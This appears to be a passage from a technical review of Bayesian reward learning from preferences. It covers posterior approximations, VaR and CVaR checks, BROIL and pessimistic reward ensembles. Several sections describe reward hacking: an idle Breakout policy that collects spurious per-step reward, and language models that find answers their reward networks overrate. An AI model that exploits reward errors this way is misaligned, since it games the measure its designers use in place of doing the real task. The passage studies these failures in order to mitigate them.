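Freezing all but the last layer of the network and sampling only that layer's weights, as in the Atari work, avoids most of these problems, because the averaged weights again give the mean reward. But the samples don't capture uncertainty about the features. Last-layer weights from different versions of the network also can't be averaged, because a weight's meaning changes when its feature does.

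Zhou and Biyik use this method as a baseline. They train the whole network by maximum likelihood, then sample the last layer with NUTS. The first run has 500 warm-up steps and 500 further steps. After each new answer, they run the sampler again with 20 warm-up steps and 500 further steps. A complete run of 60 questions took about 13 hours. For policy training, they average the outputs of the sampled networks.

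### Filtering in a subspace

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, lets every layer vary but only along 200 directions. A normal distribution over just the 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers would need a covariance matrix with about 17 million entries. With 200 directions, the matrix has 40,000. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps, discard the first 20 versions of its parameters and keep every other one after that.
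2. Find the 200 main directions in which the kept versions differ, using a singular value decomposition. Any network in the subspace then has parameters θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the last version from training, the columns of A are the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Start with a normal distribution over z, centred on zero.
4. After each answer, update this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the predicted probability of an answer by a straight line near the current mean.
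5. Draw 100 values of z and turn each one into a complete network.

If ŷ is the predicted probability that the person picks a given trajectory, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if not, the basic update in step 4 is

new mean = old mean + K(y − ŷ), with K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V),

where Σ is the covariance of z, H is the gradient of ŷ with respect to z, and V is the variance of the noise in the answers. The filter needs each answer only once, which makes it fast. Zhou and Biyik repeat the straight-line approximation five times per answer to make it more accurate.

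The distribution over z is normal, so its mean and its mode are the same point. The reward could still be either the output of the network at that point or the average output of the sampled networks. Zhou and Biyik use the average output for policy training. The two outputs should be close if the distribution is narrow, because all the sampled networks lie near θ* and each hidden unit has the same role in all of them.

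The filter's mean only approximates the posterior mean. Zhou and Biyik set V to 0.07 for every answer, but the variance of a yes-or-no answer is ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.07 when the model predicts an answer with 92% confidence. Their setting therefore suits clear-cut questions. In a one-weight problem with a standard normal prior and a feature difference of one, a single answer moves the exact posterior mean from 0 to 0.41. The repeated filter update moves the filter's mean to 0.87 with V = 0.07 and to 0.39 with V = 0.25. Zhou and Biyik also found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

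They compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, measuring how well each predicted held-out answers over the course of the 60 questions. On a normalised score, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than an ensemble of five, 0.21 higher than a normal approximation around the maximum-likelihood network, and 0.25 higher than dropout, which switches off random units to imitate sampling. Its lead over last-layer sampling was only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.064), but it took 12 minutes compared with 780 for last-layer sampling.

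Despite these differences, all five methods produced policies of similar quality, as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Every method averaged over its networks to get the reward for policy training, so these results don't compare averaging with picking one network. They do suggest that a better posterior approximation did little to improve the policy on these tasks.

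### Variational posteriors

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. In Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, a network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution over the reward. Training maximises the expected likelihood of the feedback, with a penalty for distance from a standard normal prior. Another term keeps the rewards consistent with a second network's estimates of the long-run value of each action.

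Here too, μ is both the mean and the mode. Baur and colleagues train the policy on the learned reward estimate, which is presumably μ. In the grid worlds, training the reward model took under 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a Markov chain, and they report comparable or better policies. However, in their experiments with equal amounts of feedback, they tuned each reward model over at least 125 trials and scored each trial by the policy's return, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

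The mean of a variational distribution can differ greatly from the posterior mean. Standard variational inference minimises KL(q, p), the divergence of the approximation q from the posterior p. This heavily penalises any q that puts probability where p has almost none, so a normal q tends to cover only one peak. The earlier two-peak posterior has its mode at 0 and its mean at 2.1. Its best normal approximation covers the wider peak and has a mean of 3.0, which matches neither the mode nor the posterior mean.

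MAVRL also draws the noise for each step independently. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the total reward of a 32-step segment has a standard deviation of 0.57. If the network's errors were the same at every step, that standard deviation would be 3.2. Independent noise can therefore make the uncertainty about whole trajectories look far too small, though it doesn't change μ.

Hong and colleagues put the distribution on the preference probability z instead. Their network gives each answer a utility score u and a confidence score. For a pair of answers, z has a beta distribution whose mean is σ(u₁ − u₂), the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and whose width depends on the confidence scores. A penalty with weight λ keeps the distribution close to a uniform prior. For one pair with a single example in the prompt, the best distribution has a mean of

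(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ),

which is 2/3 for λ = 1 and 11/12 for λ = 0.1. The utilities therefore stay finite even when every answer is consistent.

These utilities differ from posterior mean rewards because the probability is averaged before it is converted to a reward. With λ = 1, the optimal distribution is Beta(2, 1), and the utility difference is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The reward difference is the log odds of z, and its average under the same distribution is 1.

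### MAP training of reward models and policies

Other recent methods add a prior and look only for the posterior maximum. Xu and colleagues give each trajectory a beta prior on the probability φ that it beats an average trajectory. They include the factor for changing variables from φ to reward, so with a Beta(a, b) prior and no comparisons, the MAP reward is ln(a/b). For Beta(2, 1), the MAP reward is again 0.69 and the mean reward is again 1.

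They also learn the prior from the same comparisons used in the likelihood, which risks counting the answers twice. In the one-weight example, with four of five answers in favour, the correct mode is ln(5/2) = 0.92. Using the answers in both the prior and the likelihood gives a mode of ln(9/3) = 1.10 and a posterior that is too narrow.

This method trains the policy on rewards sampled from a learned distribution, rather than on a single reward, and aims to do well in the worst cases. One comparison tests the effect of the learned prior by replacing it with a uniform prior and changing nothing else. A simulated four-legged robot spent 21.8 time steps per episode in a risky region with the learned prior and 44.4 with the uniform prior. A swimming robot spent 113.6 and 252.4, respectively. The learned prior raised the four-legged robot's average reward but lowered the swimming robot's.

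The MAP derivation in *Residual Reward Models* penalizes the squared size of the learned correction to the designer's reward, but the experiments instead limit the correction to between −1 and 1 with an S-shaped function. This removes the gradual pull towards the designer's reward and leaves only a hard limit. The designer's reward is scaled to a standard deviation of about one, so the correction can't reverse the order of two states that the designer's reward separates by 3. The correction is an ensemble of three networks, so even this MAP method doesn't rely on a single network. In a simulated button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations reached 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

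Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, apply the idea to the policy itself, so there is no separate reward to choose. They modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. DPO treats β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The modified loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

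−ln σ(r(y₁) − Δ r(y₂)),

where Δ, between 0 and 1, is the gap between the two answers' scores under an existing reward model. With Δ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. If the answers are almost equally good, Δ is close to 0 and the loss hardly pushes the rejected answer down.

In ordinary DPO, adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the loss, so training can lower the probability of both answers as long as the gap between them grows. With Δ below 1, the offset no longer cancels, and the loss favours a high probability for the preferred answer. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with two correct solutions to an arithmetic question, which the reward model scores at 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log probability of the preferred solution from −14.3 to −121.5, while their method raised it to −10.4. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 30.6% with their method and 18.2% with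 DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions. The gain shows that the extra information from the reward model is useful, but it isn't evidence that the mode is better than the mean. The added factor also depends on which answer the person preferred, so it isn't strictly a prior.

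## Test the chosen reward against the other samples

After training a policy on one reward function, a designer can score that policy under every sample in the posterior. For a linear reward, this takes seconds and needs no further answers from the user. The scores can show that a policy does well on average but disastrously under a few samples, which the designer couldn't learn from the mean or the most likely sample alone.

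### Scoring one policy under every sample

1. Run the trained policy for about 30 episodes and average the feature totals to estimate Φ(π).
2. Put the samples in a matrix W, one weight vector per row, and compute WΦ(π). Each entry is the policy's expected reward under one sample.
3. Average the entries.
4. Sort them and read off the 5% quantile, the value that 95% of them reach or exceed.
5. Repeat this for some reference policies, including one that does nothing.

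The sampled reward vectors must all have the same length, or the longest ones will fill both ends of the sorted list. That length is arbitrary, so a quantile of 25 means little without the reference policies' quantiles for comparison.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) defines a policy's value at risk (VaR) at level α as the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 − α fraction of the return distribution. For α = 0.95, the VaR is the 5% quantile of the return and the CVaR is the average of the worst 5%.

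Ten numbers are too few for a 5% tail, so this example uses α = 0.8:

| Policy | Returns under ten samples, sorted | Average | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −12, −4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 4.0 | 3 | −8.0 |
| Q | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Eight of P's ten returns are at least 3, so its VaR is 3. Its CVaR is the average of the other two, −12 and −4, which is −8. P has a higher average return and a higher VaR than Q, but a much lower CVaR. If P's lowest return were −1,200, its VaR would still be 3, but its CVaR would drop to −602.

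A general formula covers samples with unequal probabilities as well:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) },

where X is the return and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. For P, take σ = 3. The two lowest returns fall short of it by 15 and 7, which averages 2.2 over the ten samples, and 3 − 2.2/0.2 = −8.

Estimating the tail of a distribution takes more samples than estimating its mean. If the returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the 5% quantile is about twice that of the mean. By a rough estimate, the 2020 Atari chain is equivalent to 80 independent draws, and only about four of those would fall below the 5% quantile.

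### The policy that never releases the ball

Brown and Niekum ran this check on seven policies for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Policies A to D are snapshots of one agent at successive stages of training on the real game score. The idle policy never releases the ball.

| Policy | Average over samples | 5% quantile | Steps per game | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
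| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 214 | 2.2 |
| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 630 | 16.6 |
| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 835 | 26.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 1,071 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the mean | 88.1 | 25.2 | 3,250 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 29,761 | 419.7 |
| Idle | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 99,994 | 0.0 |

A policy's average return over the samples equals its return under the mean reward, so the idle policy earns 71 times as much mean reward as the agent trained on it. The cause is probably a small positive reward at every step. An idle game lasts until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps, and an average reward of 0.063 per step adds up to 6,256.

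At the 5% quantile, the idle policy gets about −0.001 per step. Some samples therefore make an idle frame slightly good and others make it slightly bad, which adds up to a very large difference in return over a hundred thousand steps. The 12 recordings contain little evidence about which is right, presumably because none of the players sat still for a whole game. Averaging the samples leaves only the 0.063, without showing how much they vary.

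The agent trained on this mean reward scored 392.5 points partly because it optimised the reward badly, and a perfect planner would have done worse. Any policy that is optimal for the mean reward must collect at least 6,256.2 of it, and the easiest way to do that is to leave the ball alone. Ranking by the 5% quantile instead puts all seven policies in the order of their real scores.

### False alarms

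The quantile is less reliable in other games. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on the MAP reward had the highest real score of the six that Brown and Niekum tested (569.7) but the lowest 5% quantile (−176.5). Policy A had a real score of only 7.7 but a higher quantile (−163.0). The plain average over the samples ranked the Enduro policies correctly except for the two weakest, which were in the wrong order.

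Brown and colleagues repeated the Breakout check in 2020 with new features, and this time the 5% quantile ranked the idle policy above a much better one. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points but had a quantile of −370.2, while the idle policy had a quantile of 1.0. They suggest that the good policy was too different from the recordings. The best recording had scored only 32 points, so none showed the ball reaching the upper layers of bricks, and some reward samples penalised this.

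They then added one game by each policy to the ranked recordings, placing the MAP policy's game above the original 12 and the idle policy's game below them. When they reran the chain, the MAP policy's quantile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The two new rankings settled how good each policy was, which more sampling could not have done. A low quantile is therefore a reason to show the policy to the user before rejecting it.

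Long games make such extremes more likely because they multiply small differences in reward per step. Comparing games of equal length avoids this. Brown and colleagues recorded four human demonstrations of Beam Rider, each 1,000 steps long with a different aim: to play well, to play badly, to only pretend to shoot at the enemies, and to fly into their bullets. The average and the 5% quantile both ranked the first two highest and the last lowest, as did the real scores of 1,092, 396, 176 and 0.

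Subtracting a reference policy's return under the same sample before sorting also helps. Each w then gives w·(Φ(π) − Φ(π_ref)), so if some samples penalise every policy for playing, most of that penalty cancels.

### Flaws that every sample shares

The check finds only problems on which the samples disagree. In the 2019 results for Beam Rider, the policy trained on the mean scored 878.7 points, while policy D scored 2,618.5. The weaker policy still passed the check easily because the samples shared the same mistake. Its 5% quantile was 61.2, compared with 9.6 for D, so at least 95% of the samples gave it a return of 61.2 or more, about three times D's average return of 20.7.

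A missing feature has the same effect. If a household robot has no feature for broken vases, every sample gives the same reward to a path around the vase as to one through it, and the spread between samples is zero.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version for groups of reward models. Suppose five models each give an answer a score of 8. Its true quality could be 8 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

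The outside evidence can be a person who watches the policy, or a measured outcome such as the game score. Noise in an outside judge's ratings looks exactly like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors removes this artefact. They recommend judges of different kinds, such as an exact program that verifies answers and a separate language model.

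### Training for the bad cases

Instead of checking for bad cases after training, a designer can optimise for them. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of Brown, Niekum and Petrik, looks for the policy with the highest value of

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

with both terms computed over the posterior samples. At λ = 1 the result is the optimal policy for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts.

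When there are finitely many states and their dynamics are known, this is a linear program. Its variables include how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the policy's return under each sample is linear in those frequencies. The CVaR formula adds one variable per sample for the shortfall below σ. Solving the program for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. The solution can be a randomised policy. In a machine-maintenance problem with uncertain costs, the policy for the mean reward never replaced any parts, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them in younger ones.

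The weight λ sets an exchange rate. Write E₁ and C₁ for the average return and CVaR of the optimal policy for the mean reward, and E and C for those of the BROIL policy. The BROIL policy maximises the weighted sum, so λE + (1 − λ)C ≥ λE₁ + (1 − λ)C₁, and therefore

E₁ − E ≤ ((1 − λ)/λ) × (C − C₁).

At λ = 0.8, BROIL gives up average return only if each unit lost raises the CVaR by at least 4 units. In the ten-sample example, switching from P to Q lowers the average return by 1 unit, or a quarter, and raises the CVaR by 9.5. BROIL chooses Q over P for any λ below about 0.90.

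The 2020 paper compares BROIL with the policy for the mean reward but doesn't include a MAP policy. It also evaluates the policies under the posterior itself, where the mean reward's policy must have the highest average return and the λ = 0 policy the highest CVaR. This comparison can measure how much average return a cautious policy gives up, but it can't show that the user would be better off with that policy.

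In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extend BROIL to neural network policies and measure behaviour directly. Each training step uses a weighted average of the sampled rewards. At λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the samples in the worst 5% count six times as much as the others. They also trained policies on the maximum-likelihood reward, which equals the MAP reward if the prior is uniform, and on the mean reward. One simulated robot had to collect trash and stay out of a grey area, and a simulated arm had to reach a target without crossing a region of unknown value.

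| Measure | Maximum likelihood | Mean | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Steps in the unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In a third task, the Atari game Boxing, BROIL had an average score of 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7.

These gains are large, but they don't all come from caution. In the trash task, the mean reward gave about equal weight to a step in the white area and a piece of trash. If every step outside the grey area counts as white, the BROIL policy collected about 108 units of this reward per 100-step episode, while the policy trained on the mean reward collected about 100. BROIL therefore did better on the mean reward too, so training on that reward had again failed to find the best policy for it. The arm's task favours caution by design, since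 the preferences gave no information about the unknown region and the experiment counted every step there as a fault. If the region had been valuable, the cautious arm would have lost reward by avoiding it. For the trash and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues also report the λ that worked best, but a designer would have to choose λ without knowing the results.

In a navigation task with a known prior, entering a grey region was worth +5 on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. With α = 0.95 and the length of the detour ignored, the BROIL policy enters only if 5λ − 500(1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ above 0.99. A robot that stays out gives up 5 units on average each time. Extreme caution can also make training unstable. The policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

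### Pessimistic reward ensembles

Developers of language models apply the same idea to ensembles of reward networks. During training the model searches for answers with high scores, so it tends to find the answers that the networks overrate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three rules for combining the scores: take their mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the mean. They derive all three from one formula,

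r̃ = −κ ln(average of e^(−rᵢ/κ)),

where rᵢ is the score from network i and κ sets the degree of caution. A very large κ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ.

Suppose eight of ten networks give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. The formula gives 0.43 for κ = 1 and −0.84 for κ = 0.1. The variance rule gives 0.60 for κ = 1 but −6.6 for κ = 0.1, far below the lowest individual score of −1. The variance rule is also noisy for small ensembles, since the relative error of a variance estimated from five networks is about 71%.

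If the networks have different offsets, their scores need centring before any of these rules is applied. Otherwise the same network may give the lowest score for every answer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the rewards implied by several models trained with DPO. It subtracts from each reward its average on examples left out of that model's training, then takes the lowest result.

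There is encouraging evidence that pessimism helps, but it predates this theory. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments and instead cite two earlier studies. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions, but found that using the lowest score can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

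Correlated errors limit all three rules. If each network's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of five networks has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more networks can't reduce it below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the mean score overrates the best-scoring of K answers, apart from any constant offset, by √(2v ln K), where v is that variance. The bound assumes the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 100 answers, it is 3.0 with one network, 2.4 with these five and 1.4 with five whose errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab also cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that differences between networks are more useful when they arise before reward-model fine-tuning and not only during it.

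### When to keep the samples

The samples of a linear reward rarely take up enough storage to justify deleting them. A list of 100,000 vectors with 65 weights takes 26 megabytes, and thinning it to a few thousand nearly independent vectors loses little. If that is still too much, one can keep only the mean m and covariance matrix C of the weights. A policy's returns across the samples have mean m·Φ(π) and variance Φ(π)ᵀCΦ(π), which give a rough 5% quantile if the returns are close to normally distributed.

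The posterior samples are most useful if the learner will make more queries. They are also worth keeping if the robot will move to a new environment, if someone will retrain the policy, or if a rare mistake would do serious harm. They matter less if the task won't change and one policy is best, or nearly best, under almost all of them.

Such a learner may do better by acting on a random sample than on the mean. In the earlier example with two equally probable weight vectors, x is best under one, y is best under the other, and a robot that plans with the mean always picks the compromise z and loses 0.4. If the user only sees z, the robot can't learn from their feedback which weights are right.

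A robot that draws a sample at random and plans with it picks x or y, with an average loss of 0.5. Once the user has seen both, one comparison between them identifies the right weights with 99% probability if β = 5, and the average loss on each later task is then less than 0.01. A robot that plans with the most likely sample wouldn't show the user both options, because that sample stays the same until new answers arrive.

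This method is called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. It tries each policy about as often as that policy is likely to be the best under the posterior. Two random draws can lead to the same policy, which wastes a comparison, so top-two Thompson sampling redraws the second until it leads to a different one. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues base a preference-learning algorithm on this idea. They prove a bound on its simple regret, the reward lost by the policy the algorithm finally recommends, and report that an approximate version beat existing methods in simulations and image generation.

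The benefit depends on whether the samples disagree where the reward is wrong. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random for language model rewards, because the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the error. Acting on random samples is also a poor choice where a single bad trial could injure someone. If the user can compare simulated or recorded trajectories, the robot can show the user the policies of random samples and still act on the mean.
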